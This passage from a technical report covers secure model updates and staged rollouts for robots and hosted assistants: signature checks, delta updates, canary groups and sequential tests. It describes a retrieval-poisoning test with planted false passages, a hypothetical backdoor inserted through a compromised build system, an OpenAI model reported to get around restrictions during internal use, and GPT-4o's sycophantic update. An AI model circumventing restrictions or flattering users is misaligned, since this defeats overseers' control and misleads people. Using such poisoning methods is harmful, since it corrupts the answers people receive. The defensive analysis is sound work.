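Nine of the packs were attacks that a good checker should catch. The basic checker accepted six of them, and the layered checker accepted none. The layered checker took a median of 4.55 milliseconds, against 4.53 for the basic one. The extra checks only read a few lines of the manifest, so they would be about as quick for a 16-gigabyte model. Preparing the passages for the search took the Raspberry Pi almost 29 minutes, which is a good reason for the publisher to build the packs elsewhere.

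#### The flaw in the authors' own checker

The first version of the layered checker failed one of these tests. It accepted a signature from any key in its store, which still contained an old, revoked key. It then checked whether the key *named in the manifest* had been revoked. A thief with the old key could sign a pack and name the current key in the manifest. The checker accepted the pack because the signature was valid and the named key had not been revoked.

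Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review. They changed the checker to verify the signature only with the named key, added the case to the tests and reran them all. TUF avoids this mistake because revoking a key removes it from the root record, and clients count only signatures from keys still listed there.

The flaw is a good argument for using an established implementation, because the researchers were studying exactly this kind of attack and still got a check wrong at first. The flaw also shows why the score of nine out of nine is only moderate evidence, since they designed both the attacks and the defences. They did not test several things the checks depend on, such as whether an attacker could reset the stored version number or whether a power cut during installation could leave the device in a bad state.

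An offline device is also hard to protect from freeze attacks. Without a trustworthy clock, it can still reject old packs but cannot tell whether someone is withholding new ones. Even with a good clock, an expired pack may only mean that the person who delivers updates by USB stick is late.

#### A signed pack full of false answers

The eleventh pack tested what happens when the publisher signs something harmful. The test used 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. Each question had five newly written short passages that restated it and gave a wrong answer taken from another question of the same type. These 150 passages were added to the original 950, and the resulting pack was signed with the publisher's current key. Both checkers accepted it, as they should have, because it was new, unexpired, compatible and authentic.

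The model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15, and gave a different answer to the remaining one. On average, 2.9 of the three passages in the prompt were the false ones.

The system also checked the answers themselves, but this did little to help. One check makes the system decline a question when no passage is similar enough to it. With the original pack, this check worked well for questions on missing topics, rejecting 88% of them while letting through 91% of the questions it should answer. It rejected only 28% of questions whose topic was covered but whose answer was missing. The false passages repeated the wording of the questions, so their similarity scores averaged 0.80, above the threshold of 0.50.

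Another check used a small language model to judge whether the retrieved passages supported the answer. It rejected none of the 14 planted answers, because the passages had been written to support them. A simpler check, which looked for the answer's words in a passage, rejected one.

The conditions favoured the attack. False passages made up almost 14% of the new pack, and the authors did not look for the smallest number that would work. They also wrote the passages from templates, and an editor might notice templated text more easily than carefully disguised text. But the result doesn't depend much on these details, because none of the checks compares the passages with the facts. Some cover the pack's origin, version and compatibility, and others compare the passages with the question or the answer.

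### When the maker signs a bad model

Poisoned weights are harder to catch than poisoned passages, because a person can read 150 passages and find the false ones but can't find a fault by reading 16 gigabytes of numbers. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore say humans can partly audit knowledge packs but can't audit weights or adapters.

Suppose an intruder gets into the robot maker's training system and adds examples that teach version 14 to ignore people in yellow raincoats. The build system packages the weights, computes the hashes and passes them to the employees who hold the targets keys. The employees sign them, and the director assigns the package to the fleet. The package has the right version number, expiry date and hardware list, and it passes every check in TUF and Uptane. This attack is outside the scope of the Uptane standard, which explicitly excludes malware in a trusted package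 and compromised build systems. The standard suggests combining Uptane with tools that protect the earlier steps.

Requiring a threshold number of signatures gives some protection against a dishonest employee, who would have to persuade or deceive enough of the other key holders. It doesn't protect against a compromised build system if the key holders all approve whatever hash that system shows them. To detect a tampered package, they would need a way to check it that doesn't rely on the build system.

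One option is to make different people, with different keys, responsible for authenticity and safety. Uptane lets a manufacturer require several roles to sign the same record before a vehicle accepts an image. The robot maker could give one of these roles to its test team, whose keys the build system can't access, so that the robots accept only models with a signed test result. An intruder in the release team could then no longer ship a model alone.

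The test team's signature would protect only against faults that its tests find. The tests would catch a model that stops for people less reliably in general, but they would miss the fault with yellow raincoats unless somebody thought to try one. The maker therefore also has to limit how many robots receive version 14 until it has seen how the first ones behave at work.

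## How are large models delivered to and installed on many machines?

A robot with a 50 Mbit/s connection needs about 43 minutes to download its 16-gigabyte model. The fleet of 10,000 robots downloads 160 terabytes, so the maker's servers would have to send an average of 44 gigabits per second to finish in an eight-hour night.

Robots in one building may also have to share a connection. If 100 of them share 500 Mbit/s, the downloads take about seven hours. The operator can avoid this by installing a local server that downloads the package once, in just over four minutes, and passes it to the robots. Nobody has to trust this server much, because each robot still checks the package's signature and hashes.

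Each robot can download a 100-megabyte adapter in only 16 seconds, and updating the whole fleet transfers 1 terabyte in total. But the maker will eventually want to change the base model too.

### Sending only the changed weights

A delta update lists the position and new value of each weight that differs between two versions of a model. The robot copies its old model and writes the new values into the copy.

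Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose this method for distributing models to personal computers and office workstations. They claim that minor updates, such as safety patches, change 2–5% of the weights and that a delta therefore saves 95–98% of the data, but they offer no measurements for either figure. The savings also seem to leave out the data needed to record which weights changed. A simple map with one bit per weight would add 1 gigabyte for the robots' model and reduce the savings to 89–92%. Better encodings recover much of this difference, so the savings depend more on whether only 2–5% of the weights really change.

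*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training, counting a weight as changed only if it differed by more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, had changed 4–31% of the weights. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, had changed 85–94%. With a threshold a thousand times smaller, the range for reinforcement learning was 12–50%.

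A delta that reproduces the new model exactly has to include every change, however small. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, criticise the fixed tolerance as unreliable and use a test equivalent to comparing the stored bits. They found that reinforcement learning had changed 8–64% of the weights and supervised fine-tuning 81–99%. This table applies their figures to the robots' model, with two bytes for each new value, the one-bit map and no compression:

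| Update | Weights changed | Download per robot | Time at 50 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Any number | 16 GB | 43 minutes |
| Delta after supervised fine-tuning | 81–99% | 14–17 GB | 37–45 minutes |
| Delta after reinforcement learning | 8–64% | 2.3–11 GB | 6–30 minutes |
| Delta with Vinjam and Narukulla's share of changes | 2–5% | 1.3–1.8 GB | 4–5 minutes |
| Adapter | None in the base model | 0.1 GB | 16 seconds |

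After supervised fine-tuning, the maker may as well send the whole model. After reinforcement learning, sending a delta instead can save a lot of data, though probably less than claimed in the proposal. The closest tests of that claim may come from two Tulu models trained on human preferences between answers. This training changed 24% of the weights in the smaller model and 12% in the larger one.

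The name of the training method doesn't reliably predict how much of a model will change. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute small changes mainly to training data that resembles what the model already produces. Preference training on unfamiliar data changed 92% of the weights in another model, Zephyr. The maker should compute the difference between the old and new versions, then send either that difference or the full new model, whichever file is smaller.

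#### Leaving out small changes

Vinjam and Narukulla's method leaves out changes below a threshold, typically 0.0001. This could reduce the share of weights included in the delta to 2–5%, and two of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined fall in that range under their looser tolerance. But many weights are small. For a weight of 0.01, the smallest change that the usual 16-bit format can record is about 0.00006, so the delta would leave that change out.

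The robots would then run a model that differs slightly from the one the maker trained and tested. The difference may be harmless, but nobody can tell from the size of the omitted changes. If the maker omits changes below a threshold, it should rebuild the model from the delta, evaluate that version and sign its hashes.

#### Why some systems report much smaller deltas

During reinforcement learning, many machines generate answers with the current model while others train it, so the training machines must constantly send out new weights. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) updated a 7-billion-parameter model across the public internet by sending deltas, which contain only the changes to the weights. The deltas averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. About 99% of the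 16-bit weights stayed the same from one training step to the next.

Most of the 16-bit weights stay the same after a training step because of rounding. In this format, the next value above 0.5 is about 0.5039. One training step typically moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 650 steps in the same direction before the stored value changed. The training program keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, where these small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that almost every weight in the 32-bit copy changed at each step of one run, while fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights did. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only 1.27% of the changes to an 8-billion-parameter model remained after rounding.

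A release may come after hundreds or thousands of such steps. In one training run, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of changed weights rose over time and levelled off at around 20%. The 99% figure is therefore good evidence about keeping training machines in sync, but the robots' maker can't use it to predict the size of its next release.

### Why the robot must check the rebuilt model

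A valid signature shows that a delta is genuine, but not that the robot applied it correctly or to the right model. A faulty disk may have damaged the old weights, the robot may have missed the previous update, or the program that applies deltas may have a bug. In any of these cases, the robot could end up with a model that nobody has tested.

The robot therefore has to hash the rebuilt files and compare them with the signed manifest for the new version, just as it would after a full download. In Miahi and Belilovsky's system, each delta comes with a signed manifest and a hash of the expected weights, and a machine that gets a different hash discards its copy and starts again from a full download. Every model rebuilt in their experiments passed the check.

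The hashes match only if the rebuilt model is bit-for-bit identical, so Miahi and Belilovsky send each weight's new value rather than its difference from the old one. Adding differences can introduce small rounding errors, which can accumulate over a long series of updates.

A robot that still runs version 10 also can't use a delta from version 12 to version 13. The maker can keep the earlier deltas so that the robot can apply them in order, or prepare one that goes directly from version 10 to version 13. Miahi and Belilovsky publish a full copy every 50 steps, and a machine that has missed an update downloads the latest full copy and applies the deltas that follow. In their example, catching up took 315 seconds on a 400 Mbit/s connection, against about 4 seconds for a single delta. The maker should also keep the full package available, because some robots will always need it.

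### Surviving an interrupted installation

If a robot's battery dies while it is overwriting its old model's weights with new ones, the robot can be left with parts of both versions. Developers of small connected devices have long dealt with the same problem. *Secure Update of IoT Devices over Low Data Rate Wireless Networks* (Fitschen, 2021) lists surviving a loss of power or network among the requirements for a secure update, and describes a start-up program that manages two storage slots.

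With two slots, an update to the robots could work like this:

1. The robot runs version 12 from slot A and writes version 13 to slot B. If the power fails, it starts version 12 again as usual.
2. It checks the signature and hashes of everything in slot B.
3. It parks and changes one small record, which tells the start-up program to try slot B once. The robot must make this change in a single step, so that a power cut leaves either the old record or the new one.
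4. It restarts from slot B and runs a health check.
5. If the check succeeds, the robot makes slot B its normal slot. If the model fails the check, crashes or doesn't finish within five minutes, a hardware timer restarts the robot from slot A, and the robot reports the failure.

The health check might run the model on 200 recorded scenes and confirm that it stops for people and responds quickly enough. This would catch a missing file, too little memory or a detector that gives scores on the wrong scale. It would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 decisions. Automatic rollback therefore protects against a broken installation, but the operator still has to decide whether to roll back a version that installs properly and behaves badly.

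Returning to slot A can conflict with the protection against rollback attacks. If the robot raises its minimum acceptable version to 13 as soon as it installs the package, it will be unable to go back to version 12. It should raise the minimum only after version 13 has passed the health check. An attacker could then keep the robot on version 12 by cutting the power during every check, so the operator should investigate repeated failures.

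Two slots need 32 gigabytes for the weights instead of 16. The robot can also use the extra space to rebuild a model from a delta while keeping the old one intact. For an adapter update, the robot needs a second copy of only the adapter and the other small files, as long as the manifest also covers the base model that both versions share.

### Updates for small controllers

Storage is much scarcer in the small controllers that run motors and brakes. Some of these controllers may also run tiny models, for example to recognise a collision from a change in motor current. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists typical boards for such models as having 340 kilobytes to 1 megabyte of memory and 1 or 2 megabytes of storage.

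The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has designed an update format for devices like these, called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2024) defines a SUIT manifest, which describes the new code or data, where to find it and which devices it is for. The manifest also includes the cryptographic information that protects it, and can list the installation steps as simple commands. It uses a compact binary format that a small program can read.

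Huckelberry and colleagues report that SUIT, the network software and the cryptography together take up about 55 kilobytes. That is a small share of 1 megabyte of storage, but it would be a sixth of a 340-kilobyte memory. The controller also needs room for its program and model, and two slots would double the space they need. Repeated updates also wear out this kind of storage, *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2022) points out, so the maker shouldn't send frequent updates that bring little benefit.

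The IESG, the group that approves IETF standards, accepted version 33 of the SUIT manifest as a Proposed Standard, but the next version (Moran and colleagues, 2025) was still a draft in May 2025. Tools for small models may also lack secure updates. *Ariel-ML* (2025), which presents software for running models on microcontrollers, leaves a secure update system to future work.

Attacks on model updates deserve more attention than they have received. Huckelberry and colleagues rate their severity at 7.5 out of 10, tied for the highest among the attacks they consider. They counted only 9 publications on the security of tiny models between 2015 and 2023, compared with about 347 on the models and their hardware and software.

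### Why one version becomes many

Even if every update works, the robots won't all run the same model. If each of 10,000 robots independently has a 10% chance of missing its update check each night, about 10 will still lack the new version after three nights. In practice there will be more, because a robot that misses one night is often in storage or under repair and misses the next one too.

The robots may also have different chips. The newest robots might run the 16-bit model, while older ones have too little memory for it. The maker can give the older robots a quantised model, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The model takes about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Each 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so quantisation changes nearly all of the weights slightly.

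Small changes can affect safety when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the robot stops if its confidence that it sees a person is at least 0.50. The 16-bit model might give a person in dim light a score of 0.52 and the 4-bit model 0.49, so the older robot, which runs the 4-bit model, would keep moving.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to such cases. Vinjam and Narukulla give what they call indicative scores for a 70-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge: 80.5% at 16 bits, 79.8% at 8 bits, 78.2% at 4 bits and 74.1% at 2 bits. They report no experiment behind these figures. Even if these are right, the 2.3-point loss at 4 bits could be spread evenly across subjects or fall mostly on the few questions that matter for safety.

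There is little evidence on how quantisation affects safety. Huckelberry and colleagues write that quantised tiny models resist adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause mistakes) about as well as the originals. They also say that researchers know little about how compression affects robustness, and that backdoors (hidden faults that an attacker trains into a model) need more study in compressed models. Results for tiny models also may not apply to a model with 8 billion parameters.

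The maker should therefore evaluate each variant as a separate model, on the chip and serving software that the robots use. Masoudian and colleagues found that identical weights gave different answers on two serving systems. Each variant also needs its own signed manifest, because quantised files have different hashes, and its own delta from the previous file of the same kind. If the robots quantise the model themselves, the maker's signature on the 16-bit files does not cover the files they run.

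Vinjam and Narukulla go further and propose that a device switch between 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits while it runs, depending on its temperature and battery. A robot with this feature could pass its tests at 16 bits in a cool laboratory and then run at 4 bits on a hot afternoon. The maker would have to test every level the robot can use, and probably the switches between them.

With three variants and four versions still in use, the operator could have twelve different models in one fleet. Each robot's incident reports should therefore include the hash of its package and its current settings. Without that information, a fault that affects only robots running the 4-bit variant may not be noticeable in the fleet-wide average.

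### Encrypted weights and trusted hardware

Signatures protect the robots from false weights, but anyone who intercepts a download or removes a robot's disk can still copy the genuine ones. The maker can prevent this by encrypting the package and releasing the key only to approved hardware. Vinjam and Narukulla describe such a scheme:

1. Each device has a trusted execution environment, a protected part of its hardware that holds a private key.
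2. When the operator registers the device, this hardware produces an attestation, a signed report that identifies it.
3. The maker's server checks the report using certificates from the hardware's manufacturer.
4. The server encrypts the key for the weights so that only that device can recover it.
5. The device decrypts the weights and loads them into memory without writing them to disk in readable form.

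A thief who copies the encrypted package to another computer therefore can't use it. But an attacker who controls the robot while it runs may be able to read the weights from memory, unless the protected area also includes the memory the AI chip uses. Encryption also doesn't stop anyone from training an imitation on the model's answers, and it doesn't show whether the model is safe. The robot still has to verify the maker's signature.

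Vinjam and Narukulla report no test of the scheme, and the first author has applied for patents on several parts of the paper's overall design. The scheme would not suit every machine in the fleet, because many of the smallest controllers have no trusted execution environment. Encryption also complicates delta updates, because the robot has to decrypt the old weights, apply the delta in protected memory, and encrypt the result again before writing it to slot B.

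The same hardware could help the operator keep track of variants. Vinjam and Narukulla propose that a security chip sign a record of each answer. The record would contain hashes of the question, the answer and the weights' manifest, along with the number of bits in use. The chip would sign whatever record the device's software gave it, so a compromised robot could submit a false one. To address this, their design also has the auditor check a signed measurement of the software that was running.

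## How does a staged rollout work?

When version 13 of the robots' package has a valid signature and starts up properly, the maker still knows little about how it will behave at work. A staged rollout lets the maker find out gradually, usually in this order:

| Stage | What it can reveal | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Faults that the test cases cover | Nobody |
| Shadow running | Crashes, delays and changed answers on real inputs | Nobody, if the outputs have no effect |
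| Internal use | Faults in long or unusual tasks | Staff, and anyone their work affects |
| Canary group | Effects on real users and surroundings | Perhaps 1% of users or devices |
| Soak period | Faults that need time or special conditions, such as a night shift | The same group, for longer |
| Wider shares | Rarer faults, and problems under heavy load | Perhaps 10%, then 50% |
| Full release | Faults too rare for the earlier stages | Everyone |

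### Before any customer gets the update

Offline evaluation means running the model on prepared test cases. It is easy to repeat, but test cases never match real use exactly. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes a way to oversee AI systems in companies, warns that a fix can do well on a curated test set and still make the model worse on unusual real documents.

In shadow running, the operator sends a copy of each real request to the new version and discards its answers. On a robot, version 12 could control the motors while version 13 processes the same camera images and records when it would have stopped. If the robot can't run both models at once, the maker can replay its recordings on a server. But shadow running can't show the consequences of a different action. If version 13 would have turned left, the next image still shows what happened after version 12 turned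 right. Similarly, in a conversation, the user's second message is a reply to the old version's answer.

Internal use removes this limitation, because staff respond to what the new version does. In 2026, it gave OpenAI an early warning about a model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the model sometimes got around restrictions while pursuing its tasks, which the existing evaluations had missed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

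OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

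This is good evidence that internal use can find faults that offline tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI graded the results itself and the model doesn't always repeat its earlier actions in a replay. One of the unwanted actions reached a public website, so internal use didn't keep all the effects inside the company.

### Choosing the canary group

Netflix runs its canary tests as randomised experiments. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how a small share of users is randomly split into two groups, one that gets the new version and one that gets a copy of the old version. For the robots, the operator could install version 13 on 100 randomly chosen machines and compare them with another 100 that stay on version 12.

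The operator should compare the two groups over the same days. A busy holiday week brings more near-collisions with either version, so the previous week's figures would be a misleading baseline. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that developers often retrain a model because conditions are changing, and that those changes may also have corrupted the data for the new version. Researchers have done little formal study of canary tests in this situation.

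#### Assigning users or devices to a version

The operator should keep each user or device on one version throughout a stage. If the hosted assistant instead sent a random 1% of requests to the new version, 18% of users who send 20 requests would get at least one answer from it. A fault could then reach far more people than the operator intended. Conversations would also mix answers from both versions, making it hard to tell which version caused a problem, and harm that builds up over many replies might not appear at all.

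A server can assign users by hashing each user's ID together with the name of the release and converting the result into a number from 0 to 99. When the rollout is at 1%, only users with the number 0 get the new version, and at 10%, users with the numbers 0 to 9 get it. Nobody switches back and forth between versions as the rollout grows, and different people go first in the next release.

The analysis has to account for this assignment. Fifty harmful answers to one persistent user are much weaker evidence of a general fault than one harmful answer to each of fifty users. The streaming tests in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) use the device as the experimental unit, and statistically adjusting for known differences between devices made those tests faster.

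#### Making the group resemble the fleet

Testing an update first on the newest robots in a well-lit warehouse near the maker's office would not show how it performs in dim light or on the 4-bit variant, since those robots all run the 16-bit model.

Random selection mostly solves this, but it can miss small groups. If 100 of the 10,000 robots have an unusual camera, there is a 36% chance that a random canary group of 100 contains none of them. The operator can divide the fleet by hardware, model variant and type of site, then choose some robots at random from each group. It should choose the comparison robots the same way.

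#### Staged access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI chose the first users of its model GPT-6 Astra mainly to prevent misuse. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work first, then more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

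The general release was also staged. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI said that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the first phase was meant to give businesses time to address vulnerabilities.

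Choosing organisations this way reduces the risk of misuse, but their staff don't represent the public well. They probably ask different questions and have less reason to look for ways around the safeguards, so a few days without trouble among them is weak evidence about how the model will behave in ChatGPT. *Path to Astra* doesn't state which results would allow or stop wider access. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring after release. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, though OpenAI expects them to interrupt some legitimate work.

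### Release gates and automatic return

For the robots' canary stage, the release gate might require at least 50,000 safety-relevant decisions, no failures to detect a person, and response times within the limit for every model variant. The operator should write these requirements down beforehand, because people under pressure to ship can usually find a reason to excuse a bad result.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, provides gates as a ready-made feature of SageMaker, its service for hosting models. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* offers several ways to move traffic to a new model. The canary mode works like this, with the settings from the example in AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting*:

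1. SageMaker sets up new servers beside the old ones.
2. It turns on 30% of the new servers' capacity and sends them part of the traffic.
3. For ten minutes, alarms watch measurements that the operator has chosen.
4. If an alarm goes off, all traffic returns to the old servers. Otherwise, the rest moves to the new ones.
5. After another ten minutes without an alarm, SageMaker shuts down the old servers.

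The linear mode moves traffic in equal steps and monitors the alarms after each one. If an alarm goes off at any step, all traffic goes back, as AWS's *Use linear traffic shifting* explains.

These settings suit faults that appear quickly. The longest permitted wait between steps is one hour, according to AWS's *TrafficRoutingConfig*. A 1% canary of the hosted assistant gives about 42,000 responses in an hour. If the update adds one harmful output per 100,000 responses, the canary will probably produce none of these added outputs in that time. The canary mode then moves all the remaining traffic at once, and the linear mode can't start below 10%. An operator who wants to spend a week at 1% and another week at 5% has to arrange those stages separately.

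The automatic return also works only if the operator sets up alarms. The example alarms in AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* track errors and slow responses, which would not reveal a model that has started to help with dangerous requests. Operators can add their own measurements, such as the share of answers that a safety classifier flags. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests alerts for leaked data and unusual patterns of tool use (the actions a model takes in other software).

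Even simple alarms need testing. AWS's example error alarm covers two ten-minute periods, but its example canary stage lasts only ten minutes. An operator who copied both would probably move all the traffic before the alarm could go off. Both example alarms also treat missing data as healthy, so they wouldn't go off if a new version stopped reporting.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a rollout when no automatic alarm has gone off. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit stop condition and explicit authority to stop, along with records of both versions' hashes, the amount of exposure, the measurements and any reason for rollback. The paper concerns AI agents that propose changes to themselves. Such an agent shouldn't change during the canary stage, because the operator would be watching a different version from the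 one that passed the tests. If it does change, the new version should normally go back to the start of the process.

Customers of a hosted model can set gates too. Chishti and colleagues propose that a customer write down how the model may behave in its application, test each category of risk, and block an update that fails. This works only while the provider keeps the old version available. Changes to a customer's own system prompt need the same care. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving them to 5–10% of traffic and watching for 24 to 48 hours. (Anthropic, too, promised soak periods after its Claude Code faults.)

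### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

Operators want to check the canary group often, because an early warning limits the harm. With ordinary statistical tests, frequent checks produce many false alarms. Such a test typically has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when the two versions are equally good, but only if the operator runs it once, at a time chosen beforehand. The difference between the groups goes up and down by chance as data arrive, so each extra check is another opportunity for a chance difference to look significant.

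*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured how often repeated testing gives false alarms by simulating surveys with no real effect. Running an ordinary test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, gave a false alarm in about 35% of simulations. If the checks never end, the rate approaches 100%, according to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016). Netflix's canary system used tests that are valid only if run once, but Lindon and colleagues found that developers ran them repeatedly to catch faults early.

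#### How a sequential test works

A sequential test limits the total chance of a false alarm, no matter how often the operator checks. A simple one works like a series of bets.

Suppose the canary and comparison groups of robots are the same size and equally busy. If the two versions are equally safe, each incident is equally likely to come from either group. If version 13 causes twice as many incidents, two out of three will come from the canary group. The operator starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each incident:

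- If the incident was in the canary group, multiply the score by 4/3 (a probability of 2/3 divided by 1/2).
- If it was in the comparison group, multiply the score by 2/3 (1/3 divided by 1/2).
- If the score reaches 20, stop the rollout.

When the versions are equally safe, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the expected score stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the operator can check the score after every incident and stop at any time. If version 13 causes twice as many incidents, the score tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 55 incidents on average, though eleven in a row from the canary group would be enough.

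Practical versions work without guessing that the risk has doubled. One widely used method averages over many possible effect sizes. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) uses sequential tests to produce p-values (the usual measure of evidence against "no difference") that remain valid whenever the user stops the test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for counts of events such as software errors. In the survey simulations, the sequential test kept false alarms below 5%.

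For the same amount of data, a sequential test is less likely to detect a small regression than a single ordinary test at the end. It may also raise no alarm simply because there is too little data. If a fault causes one extra incident every ten days among 100 robots, it would take about 110 days to cause even eleven. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stopping rule, which ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. With this rule, the developer also knows in advance the largest sample the test could need.

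They also argue against comparing only averages. Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. An update can leave the average delay unchanged but cause more very long delays, so their test compares the whole distribution. Very long delays mainly hurt people whose connections are already slow. The robots' operator has an even stronger reason to compare whole distributions, because the average stopping distance could stay the same while the worst 1% of stops got longer.

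### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it had widespread effects because many large organisations use CrowdStrike's software.

The update was authentic. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that the software accepts such updates only from CrowdStrike's own servers and checks each file against a SHA-256 hash. Nothing suggests these checks failed.

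According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), Windows crashed because CrowdStrike's program on customers' computers tried to read an input that didn't exist. The file contained patterns for detecting attacks. The definition of these patterns listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier patterns accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. One of the new patterns required a specific value, which made the program try to read the missing input.

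Several checks had missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field. The program that validated new files assumed that all 21 inputs would be there.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). They went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file went through a faster channel for responding to new threats, which did not have these stages. The company had relied on a stress test from March, the validation program and four earlier releases that had worked.

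CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but some of the others kept crashing before they could download the replacement, so people had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers online with CrowdStrike's software was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

A canary group would almost certainly have caught this fault, because computers crashed soon after they received the file. But 1% of the affected computers would still have been 85,000, so the first group should have been much smaller than that. The company's own computers would probably have been enough.

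CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages. After a canary test, each file goes to increasingly large groups, with a soak period after each step, and customers can choose when and where to install it. The company also fixed the mismatch and added a check that prevents the program from reading beyond its inputs, and it now tests every field with specific values.

The file was configuration data, separate from CrowdStrike's AI models. The case strongly supports staging even changes that look too small or routine to need it. It gives less reason to expect staging to catch a safety regression in a model, because such regressions rarely crash anything.

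### When a fix cannot wait

The stages that limit the harm from a bad update also delay a good one. CrowdStrike had a good reason to want a fast channel, because attackers can act before a soak period ends. Suppose version 12 of the robots' package causes 10 incidents a day across the fleet, and version 13 fixes the fault. If the operator keeps version 13 at 1% of the fleet for seven days, 10% for four days and 50% for three days, about 120 incidents will occur that an immediate full release would have prevented.

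A faster rollout might spend one hour at 1%, four hours at 10% and twelve hours at 50%. This would limit incidents to about 4 if the robots can install the update right away. But the 100 canary robots make only about 400 safety-relevant decisions in the first hour. Those decisions would probably reveal a new fault that occurs once in 100 decisions, but would almost certainly not reveal one that occurs once in 100,000.

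The operator can often reduce the danger without rushing out a new model. If the fault first appeared in version 12, going back to version 11 may be safer than releasing version 13 early. If the fault is older, the operator can slow the robots down or keep them out of areas with children until the fix has passed every stage of the rollout.

Some fixes will still need a fast path. A sensible operator would limit it in several ways:

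- It is open only to narrow changes, such as a lower speed limit or an additional blocking rule. New weights can change behaviour anywhere, so they go through the normal stages.
- The signature checks, the health check and a small canary group remain. The soak period may shrink to an hour, but not to zero.
- A named person approves each use and records the reason, so that the fast path doesn't become the usual one.
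- The fix expires after, say, two weeks unless it has passed the full set of stages by then.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a working staged rollout for a filter that detects and blocks attacks on language models. The developers can release new detection patterns quickly, while larger changes go through lengthy quality checks. Each new version runs beside the old ones, which never change, and a central program routes each customer's requests to one of the versions. The developers can therefore run a new version in shadow mode, move customers to it gradually and immediately return them to an old version.

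The paper claims that updates can go straight into production because they can't affect existing systems. Leaving those systems unchanged protects customers who stay on the old version. But the new version could still block valid requests from customers who switch to it, so these updates need a canary stage too. CrowdStrike also described its pattern files as configuration data rather than code, and expected its software to handle bad ones gracefully.

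## What happened when updates to deployed AI systems went wrong?

Detailed public records exist for at least five updates that made an AI system worse but left it running. The developers wrote most of these records. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs on their websites, and Tesla and Waymo filed theirs with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo is the only one of the four companies for which there is much evidence from outsiders.

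A developer knows its own system best, but it also chooses which details to report. Somebody noticed the fault in all five cases, so these cases probably make such faults look easier to find than they are.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

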